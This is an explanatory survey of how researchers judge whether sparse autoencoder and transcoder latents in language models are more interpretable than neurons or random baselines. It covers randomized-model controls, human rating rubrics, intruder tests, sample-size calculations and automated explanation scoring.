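# Interpretability of sparse dictionary latents compared with neurons and random baselines

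## What is compared, and why a baseline is needed

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into parts that a person can understand. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a few active latents, which are entries in a long dictionary. A latent often has a short description, such as "text in Arabic script", while the model's own neurons often have none. Many researchers take this contrast as a sign that language models store more concepts than they have dimensions.

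### Activations, neurons and directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes vectors of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer adds its output to a running total that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The total starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for the token before any processing. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

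Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. The MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back to the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrices form a hidden layer, typically four times as wide as the residual stream, and a neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer. Gemma, Qwen and Llama models use a gated version, in which the activity of neuron $i$ is $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are linear functions of the input. This activity can be positive or negative, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each such neuron as two units, one for each sign.

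A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in the space of activations, and its activity on a token with activation $x$ is the dot product $v \cdot x$. A neuron is the special case where $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Neurons are natural candidates for meaningful directions because the nonlinear function acts on them one by one. Nothing similar singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. In theory, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. In practice, the coordinates are still special, an effect that *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally traces to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights in training.

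Three other kinds of direction serve as comparisons. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose activities are as statistically independent as possible. A random direction is chosen without using the data, for instance by drawing uniformly from all vectors of length 1. PCA and ordinary ICA give at most one direction per dimension. Below, "unit" means anything whose activity a person or a program can rate, whether a neuron, a latent, or a PCA, ICA or random direction.

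### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE has one hidden layer. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ dimensions, it computes $m$ latent activities $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = f\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j .$$

Row $j$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction used to detect latent $j$. Column $d_j$ of the decoder matrix is the direction that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary, which is overcomplete when $m$ exceeds $n$. The $b$ terms are learned offsets.

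The activation function $f$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, while the second term charges for the total activity of the latents and pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser activity. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent activities on each token, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out in their primer on the method.

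The sparsity requirement makes the problem hard. Without it, an SAE with $2n$ latents could rebuild every activation perfectly just by copying the coordinates, using one latent for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values.

Three numbers describe a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The expansion factor is $m/n$. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for:

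$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2},$$

which is 0 when the SAE does no better than always guessing the mean activation and 1 when it reconstructs perfectly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, worked with the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents (an expansion factor of 8) most closely. Dictionaries for larger models are bigger in absolute terms. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used an expansion factor of 32 on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, which gives 73,728 latents, and set L0 between 80 and 320.

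A transcoder has the same structure and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its training loss is

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

in the form given by *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). An SAE describes the state of the network at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of its computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes this per-layer transcoder from the cross-layer kind, which reads one MLP block's input and helps predict the outputs of all later MLP blocks as well.

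Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trace the idea behind sparse dictionary latents to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who showed in 1996 that a sparse code for natural images reproduces the response patterns of simple cells in the visual cortex. Autoencoders first became popular for compression, where they have fewer hidden entries than inputs and behave much like PCA. By the early 2010s researchers were training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) directly on images and finding latents for edges. Researchers first applied SAEs to language model activations in 2022 and 2023, and by 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

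### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, and a monosemantic unit responds to one. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so no short phrase could describe what it did.

One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it must use directions that are not all at right angles to one another. "Feature" here means a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried several definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and committed to none.

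A case with three features and two dimensions shows how this can work. Let the features have directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The activation is then $(1, 0)$, and its dot products with the three directions give the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the activation is $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the correct features appear at half strength. If all three are active with strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

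Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the network reads those without error. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on artificial data of this kind. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, a network with only two dimensions arranged all five as a regular pentagon. A network without the ReLU gains nothing from storing extra features, because it cannot remove the interference between them.

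The coordinates in the triangle are also polysemantic. The first coordinate rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, and no rotation of the axes gives each feature its own coordinate. An SAE with three latents could assign one to each $d_j$, and only one would need to be active on most inputs.

Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, however. Suppose two features in two dimensions have directions $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ and $(0.71,\,-0.71)$. Both coordinates respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as dimensions. The coordinate axes are not aligned with the features, and ICA could find the right directions if the features are independent and sparse. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only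 one feature, the best achievable prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

### The two claims

The *interpretability claim* is that SAE and transcoder latents are rated easier to understand than other units, whether the judge is a person or a language model that must predict a unit's activity from a written description. Bricken and colleagues say the most important claim of their paper is that latents are more monosemantic than neurons. This is less settled than Peng and colleagues imply when they repeat it as established background. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations of neurons in Gemma 3 4B are about as monosemantic as those of transcoder latents, but that neurons are less monosemantic when the examples come from the whole range of activity.

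The *superposition claim* is that this ease of understanding shows that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. It needs more evidence than the interpretability claim, since latents could get better ratings than neurons merely because the neurons are badly placed axes, as in the two-feature case above. The number of latents is not evidence by itself either, because the researcher chooses it before training. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

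Usefulness is a separate question. Peng and colleagues review large evaluations in which SAEs performed worse than simple methods. For example, logistic regression was better at detecting a known concept, and prompting was better at steering a model's output. These results are evidence against certain uses of SAEs, but they do not settle either claim.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Suppose a latent is active only on the word "nature". Given the description "the word *nature*", a language model predicts without error where the latent is active, so the latent gets a perfect score. That score alone does not show that the SAE has found a concept the network learned.

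Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained transformer, then trained an SAE on the activations of the result. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, such as "nature", "span", "file" and the full stop. Even a shuffled embedding matrix gives each token its own fixed vector, which an SAE can pick up from the activations. A perfect interpretability score for such a latent would therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network had learned. Bricken and colleagues could make little sense of the shuffled network's other latents, and they concluded that training does create richer structure. A high average score can reveal that difference only when compared with the score of an untrained network.

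Random weights can preserve more than the identity of a token. Heap and colleagues point out that if an input has the form $x = Dz$, with $z$ sparse and longer than $x$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but leaves $z$ the same. If language already has this structure when it enters the network, an SAE may find it in later layers whether or not the layers in between have learned anything.

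An SAE experiment involves two trained models, the language model and the SAE. Training either one can produce a good score, so each needs its own control. A randomized transformer, which has random weights, removes the learning in the language model. A frozen baseline removes much of the learning in the SAE's dictionary. To build one, Korznikov and colleagues fix the SAE's encoder or decoder directions at random values, or keep the decoder directions near such values, and train the rest.

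The precedent comes from image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a network's decision, and for years researchers judged these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

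Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM changed substantially when the network was randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomized, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained model. Maps from two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, could mislead a viewer. The outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the map's values had stopped correlating with those of the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input image or something close to it, so the image remains visible in the map.

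Adebayo and colleagues concluded only that a method whose output does not depend on a model's weights cannot help with tasks that do, such as debugging the model. Whether a method passes the randomization test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. A baseline result for SAEs is likewise specific to the model and text used to obtain it.

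The analogy with saliency maps is inexact in one respect. Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same image, so a match meant that the explanation had not changed. SAE studies usually compare average scores over a sample of latents, and two dictionaries with the same average can contain quite different latents. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found what a trained transformer has learned, not that SAEs miss it.

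## Sampling units and having people rate them

The most direct way to test whether latents are more interpretable than neurons is to have people rate samples of both and compare the ratings. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 because they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment. The result depends on which units the researchers sample, what they show raters about each one, and how the raters assign scores.

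### Setting up the comparison

The researcher first draws units at random from each basis, meaning each set of directions under comparison, because only a random sample can show what a typical unit is like. Bricken and colleagues also wrote detailed case studies of latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 strings and Hebrew, which they chose because simple rules can recognize those kinds of text. These case studies show that some latents are very specific.

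Some latents are dead, or never active, so there is nothing to show a rater. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were inactive on all 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. The researchers excluded both groups, 11% of the dictionary in total. Excluding the dead latents does no harm, but excluding the very rare ones favors the dictionary slightly, since almost none of them made sense on inspection. If all 292 had scored zero, including them would have lowered the latents' mean by about 7%. The count of dead latents also depends on how much text is sampled. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens will look dead in a sample of 1,000 tokens but not in one of 100 million.

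Raters should not know which basis a unit comes from. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which compared two kinds of SAE, raters saw latents in random order, with no sign of which SAE, layer or part of the model each came from. Hiding whether a unit is a latent or a neuron is harder, because their patterns of activity differ. In Bricken and colleagues' random text samples, 54% of the average neuron's activations were zero, compared with 88% for the average latent. A rater who sees nearly half of the tokens highlighted can guess that the unit is a neuron.

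Raters should see examples from the whole range of a unit's activity. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when a rater sees only the examples that activate them most, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test on top examples measures only recall, the share of strong activations that fit a description. Suppose a neuron in an image model responds strongly to some dogs and weakly to cars. The description "dog" fits every top image, but it misses the cars and wrongly predicts activity on the other dogs.

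To cover a unit's activation range, Bricken and colleagues divided the span from zero to the unit's maximum into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled evenly from them. The other common method is to sample evenly from deciles, each holding a tenth of the examples that activate the unit. Since weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, raters see mostly weak examples with deciles, while equal-width intervals give the rare strong ones much more weight. A unit that is clear only near its maximum will therefore get higher ratings with equal-width intervals.

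The researcher also needs a fixed rubric, and more than one rater because individual raters make many mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, even with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". If 10 images out of 1,000 contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 of the others. A majority vote among three such raters cuts the false marks to about 46 if the raters err independently. Screening raters also helps. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of SAE latents in image models, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues kept only the 377 of about 440 participants who passed checks on practice trials, attention and completion time.

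Agreement between raters means little unless they work separately. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two of the authors rated the same descriptions of latents without seeing each other's labels or the scores that the system had assigned. The way of measuring agreement matters as well. Suppose two raters must say whether a latent is active on each of many examples, and each answers "no" 90% of the time. They would agree on 82% of the examples even if they answered at random ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

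$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If these two raters agreed on 90% of the examples, kappa would be only 0.44. The same effect may explain two very different figures in *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs. Three annotators predicted where 30 latents would be active, and their answers matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. The correlation between the human and machine scores was 0.74.

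### The 2023 rating of latents and neurons

Bricken and colleagues rated units from their one-layer transformer. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 activity intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each unit he formed an interpretation from its examples and from the tokens that it makes more likely to come next. He then scored it on this rubric:

| Question | Points |
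|---|---|
| How confident are you in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the tokens with high activity fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those do not fit, is the effect on them clearly different in size? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks on the third question cannot earn the point for the fourth. Jermyn and his colleagues regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of a latent scored 12.

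As a cross-check, the researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude write a description of each unit and use it to predict the unit's activity on 540 tokens of unseen text. The predictions correlated significantly better with the true activity for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the description to judge whether the unit makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

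A gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale is far too large to be due to sampling error, and Claude's predictions are consistent with it. However, the only human rater was an author who had helped write the rubric, so there is no figure for agreement between raters. The rubric also has no rule for a unit with two clear meanings. A neuron that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests might get 0 from a rater who looks for a single theme, but several points from one who accepts "Korean text or HTTP requests" as an interpretation.

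Up to 3 of the rubric's 14 points depend on the unit's effect on the output, and latents from the shuffled transformer scored zero on these points. Including them makes the rubric stricter than one based on activity alone, and makes a high total harder to explain by patterns in the text. The points for confidence are more doubtful. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe latents from six image models and to say how sure they were. Participants were most confident about latents from the model DINOv2, but agreed with one another least about what those latents represented.

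Anthropic researchers later extended the comparison to a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, by manually inspecting random samples of 50 neurons and 50 latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) reports that the neurons seemed significantly less interpretable than the latents and typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

### Ratings by outside researchers

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a larger pool of raters and a simpler scale. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters, with 64 latents per activation dimension. Each rater saw the tokens that activated a unit most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed the unit, and passages with the unit's activity marked in shades of blue. The rater then wrote a description and scored the unit's interpretability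 from 0 to 100.

Some of the units were a random sample. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated causal effect on one of two tasks. In the first task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like do/does". In the second, a classifier built on the model had to infer a person's profession from a short biography. The mean ratings were:

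| How the researchers chose the units | Latents | "Neurons" |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Largest effect on the profession classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The quotation marks are needed because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector. They trained their SAEs on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and on the residual stream. Unlike the hidden entries of an MLP block, the coordinates of these vectors do not each pass through a nonlinear function. The random latents' 20-point lead is therefore over a weaker baseline than the one Bricken and colleagues used, and does not establish how latents compare with an MLP's hidden neurons.

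The raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training program in AI safety research, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced the results. A random sample of people would probably have disagreed more. The raters also tended to describe units by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. A unit that tracks grammar could thus get a low rating even if it behaves with perfect regularity, which would lower the ratings of whichever basis has more such units.

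### Which latents should count

Latents with large causal effects got better ratings than random latents, by 9.5 points for verb agreement and 28.7 for the profession classifier. The ratings of the "neurons" hardly changed with the selection method. The advantage of latents over "neurons" therefore ranges from 20 to more than 45 points within a single experiment, depending on how the researchers chose the units.

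Frequency of activity can matter just as much. If $s_j$ is the rating of latent $j$ and $p_j$ is the share of tokens on which it is active, the two natural averages over a dictionary of $m$ latents are

$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{active}} = \frac{\sum_j p_j\, s_j}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

If $p_j$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $j$ is active, the sum of the $p_j$ is L0, the mean number of active latents per token. A researcher estimates the uniform average by sampling latents uniformly from the dictionary, and the average weighted by $p_j$ by sampling uniformly from all pairs of a token and a latent active on it.

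Take a dictionary of 1,000 latents. Suppose 900 are rare, each active on one token in 10,000, and rated 90. The other 100 are each active on one token in 100 and rated 30. The uniform average is 84. On a typical token, though, the frequent latents do most of the work. They contribute $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ to L0 and the rare ones only $900 \times 0.0001 = 0.09$, so the average weighted by activity is

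$$\frac{0.09 \times 90 + 1 \times 30}{1.09} \approx 35.$$

Someone browsing the dictionary would find it clear, but would find most of the active latents obscure when trying to explain what the model does with a given sentence.

The example is invented, but real dictionaries have the uneven frequencies it needs. Bricken and colleagues' latents typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so one latent at the top of that range carries as much weight as a thousand at the bottom. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs on a document-search model and found, in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, that the most frequent latents tend to be abstract and harder to interpret. The two averages can differ less for neurons, because if the average neuron is active on about 46% of tokens, no neuron can count for much more than twice as much as the average one.

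Uniform sampling suits the claim that a typical latent is easier to understand than a typical neuron. It also makes the result depend on the size of the dictionary, since a larger one usually adds many rare latents, and each counts as much as a frequent one. Weighting by activity is more relevant to the claim that latents make a model's activations easier to understand. Colin and colleagues went further and rated the three latents that mattered most to each model's prediction on each of 559 images.

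One practical compromise is to group the latents by frequency and draw the same number from each group, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did with four groups. The sample then includes both rare and frequent latents, and the researcher can compute either average by weighting the groups.

### How many units a comparison needs

Let $s$ now stand for the standard deviation of ratings across units. The mean of $n$ randomly drawn units has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance).

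Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and have a standard deviation of 30 among both latents and neurons:

| Units of each kind | Standard error of each mean | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 17 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 6 |

With this spread, 35 units of each kind would be enough to detect the 20-point lead that random latents had in Marks and colleagues' ratings. Detecting a 5-point lead would take about 565 of each kind. Gaps that small are realistic when latents are compared with a stronger baseline. Ye, Suzuki and Inaba found only a minimal advantage for SAEs over the vectors already stored in a model's MLP blocks (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

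Small samples are a particular problem when researchers want to show that two things are equally good. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* presents a dictionary with fewer learned values than a standard one and finds the two statistically indistinguishable in interpretability. Language models rated 25 latents from each dictionary on a scale of 1 to 5. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the comparison would have missed a true difference of half a point more than half the time.

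More ratings do not always help as much as more units. Suppose the standard deviation of 30 combines real differences between units (24) with disagreement between raters (18), since $24^2 + 18^2 = 30^2$. A researcher who can afford 400 ratings could spend them on 400 units with one rating each, for a standard error of 1.5. Four ratings for each of 100 units would give

$$\sqrt{\frac{24^2}{100} + \frac{18^2}{400}} \approx 2.6.$$

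The extra ratings make each unit's score more accurate but don't reduce the error that comes from which units happened to be sampled. In a pilot study with 80 latents and 10 trials for each, Colin and colleagues also found that the number of latents mattered more for a stable average than the number of trials per latent. They therefore tested between 500 and 1,300 latents for each model in the main study. It still makes sense to give some units to several raters, since agreement cannot be measured otherwise.

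The 412 intervals in Bricken and colleagues' rating carry less information than 412 independent observations, because they come from 162 units, about 2.5 per unit, and Jermyn judged all the intervals of a unit against the same interpretation. If scores within a unit have a correlation of 0.8, the 412 intervals carry about as much information as 184 independent ones.

Rating more units does not remove a rater's bias. If a single rater scores neurons 5 points lower than most people would, the comparison will be off by about 5 points whether it uses 50 units or 5,000. Detecting this bias requires additional raters.

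### Intruder tests

In an intruder test, people try to pick out the example that does not belong with the others. Their answers can be scored as right or wrong, unlike rubric ratings, which are opinions. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 to evaluate topic models, which sort words into themes. Participants saw a list of words from one theme with an outsider mixed in, and the theme counted as coherent if they could spot the outsider.

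Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the test to latents. The rater sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four of them activate the latent, all from the same decile of its activity, and the tokens on which it is active are highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, does not activate the latent but does activate another latent in the dictionary. The researchers highlight random tokens in the intruder, about as many as in the other passages, so that the highlighting doesn't reveal the answer. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The rater doesn't have to describe the latent's meaning, so a latent can do well if its pattern is easy to see, even if it is hard to describe.

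Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. The latents came from four SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP blocks at different depths. Average accuracy was 64% overall and 78% for the deciles with the strongest activity. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. On a set of 40 latents, two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87. An earlier version of the study, Paulo and Belrose (2025), found a similar average of 65% on 56 latents.

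The scores of individual latents are much less certain, because the human raters saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most of them. With 10 sets, a rater who guesses every time has a 12% chance of scoring 40% or more. That rater would score below 30% only about two thirds of the time, so the one-in-seven figure may leave out some latents that make no sense.

A good score does not prove that a latent is monosemantic, either. Consider a unit that responds equally often to Korean text and to HTTP requests, and a rater who simply looks for the passage unlike all the others. Among the four activating passages, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all are of the same kind and a 3 in 8 chance of two of each. The intruder stands out in both cases. The remaining half of the time, three passages are of one kind and one is of the other, so the rater must choose between two odd ones out and is right half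 the time. The expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%,$$

which is higher than the human average for latents. The test is good at finding units with no visible pattern and poor at separating one meaning from two.

Results from different versions of the test are hard to compare. Park and colleagues had a language model find one random intruder among nine passages that activate a latent most strongly. Its accuracy was 86% for their sparsest SAE and 76% for their least sparse. Guessing would give 10%, and the most strongly activating passages are the easiest to recognize, so a higher figure than Paulo and Belrose's does not mean that the latents are easier to interpret.

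Even the accuracy assumed for guessing can be wrong. Colin and colleagues examined an older test for image models, in which participants see images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it responds to. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because participants could rule out an answer using the weakly activating images. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original results, at 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 scores higher relative to these corrected baselines.

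The same lesson applies to latents and neurons, because the clues available to a guesser could also differ between them. Paulo and Belrose's 64% shows that people can recognize the pattern behind many latents, but they did not test neurons, so it doesn't show that latents are easier to recognize. Their test would also need some redesign to work on neurons. If a neuron is active on 46% of tokens, and tokens were independent, fewer than one in a hundred million 32-token passages would leave it inactive throughout. The researcher would have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive, and the result could depend on that choice.

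Most recent human studies of latents were not designed to compare them with neurons. Colin and colleagues compared image models, using SAE latents for all of them. Other studies use human judgments to check an automatic measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, Mechanical Turk workers answered 1,000 questions about pairs of image sets, each set showing the images that most activate one unit. The workers' choices agreed with the automatic scores 93.5% of the time when the two units' scores were far apart, but only 55.7% of the time, little better than chance, when the scores were nearly equal.

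## Scoring units automatically

A study with human raters can cover a few hundred units, but a single SAE can have more than 100,000 latents. Researchers therefore leave most of the rating to language models. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard procedure, originally for neurons. One model, the explainer, writes a short description of a unit from passages that activate it. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict the unit's activity on new text. The auto-interpretability score measures how closely these predictions match the unit's actual activity.

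### From activations to a description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to latents of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first recorded where each latent was active in 10 million tokens of text. A latent can be scored only if it fires on the sampled text. In a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 latents per layer, 15% never fired on this sample, compared with only 1% on text closer to what the SAE was trained on.

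For each latent, the researchers then drew 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed the strength of each activation. Llama 3.1 70B read the passages and wrote a description. The researchers estimated that this step costs $200 for a million latents, far less than checking the descriptions afterwards. The check needs passages that Llama has not read, since a description could otherwise match the examples but not the unit's behavior on other text.

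### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and sorting

In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts how active the unit is on every token. If $a_t$ is the true activity on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ the prediction, the score is the correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}},$$

taken over all tokens of all test passages together. Only the pattern of the predictions matters, because doubling them all or adding a constant leaves $r$ unchanged. Perfect predictions score 1, and a description of some other unit should score about 0.

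Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe and simulate all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scoring by correlation took less computation than the causal test it stood in for, in which the researchers replaced a neuron's real activity with the simulated activity and measured how much the model's output changed. Bills and colleagues also took random directions in layer 10 and adjusted each one to raise its score. The adjusted directions averaged 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The comparison favors the adjusted directions because they were optimized for the score itself, but it does show that GPT-4 could describe some directions in that layer much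 better than the average neuron.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed several less demanding tests, two of which are now common. In detection, the scorer is given a whole passage and predicts whether the unit is active anywhere in it. The score is the share of correct predictions, a definition that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) still uses. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer classifies whether they all fit the description. The unit is active on the marked tokens in some passages and inactive on them in the others.

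The two tests catch different mistakes. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline described one Gemma latent as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.90 in fuzzing, where the marks pointed to verbs such as "is", but only 0.43 in detection, because linking verbs are common and the description didn't indicate which passages activated the latent. Another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, where the scorer had to work out which parts of an address were active.

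Sort tests don't require a description of the unit. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, showed Claude the passages that most strongly activate each of two latents, then asked which latent a further passage was more likely to activate. Two randomly drawn latents usually differ in topic, which makes them much easier to tell apart than latents with related meanings. As in the intruder test, a polysemantic unit can still score well, because the model can match a new passage to any of the unit's meanings.

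Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs below for Llama 3.1 70B with 100 passages per latent. The lower figure for simulation applies only when the scorer's probabilities for its own prompt tokens are available, and providers of the leading closed models did not offer them.

| Test | What the scorer predicts | Score from guessing | Cost for 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activity on every token | 0 (correlation) | $3,600 or $18,700 |
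| Detection | Whether a passage activates the unit | 50% if half do | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are active | 50% if half are | $676 |
| Sorting | Which of two units a passage activates | 50% | No published estimate |

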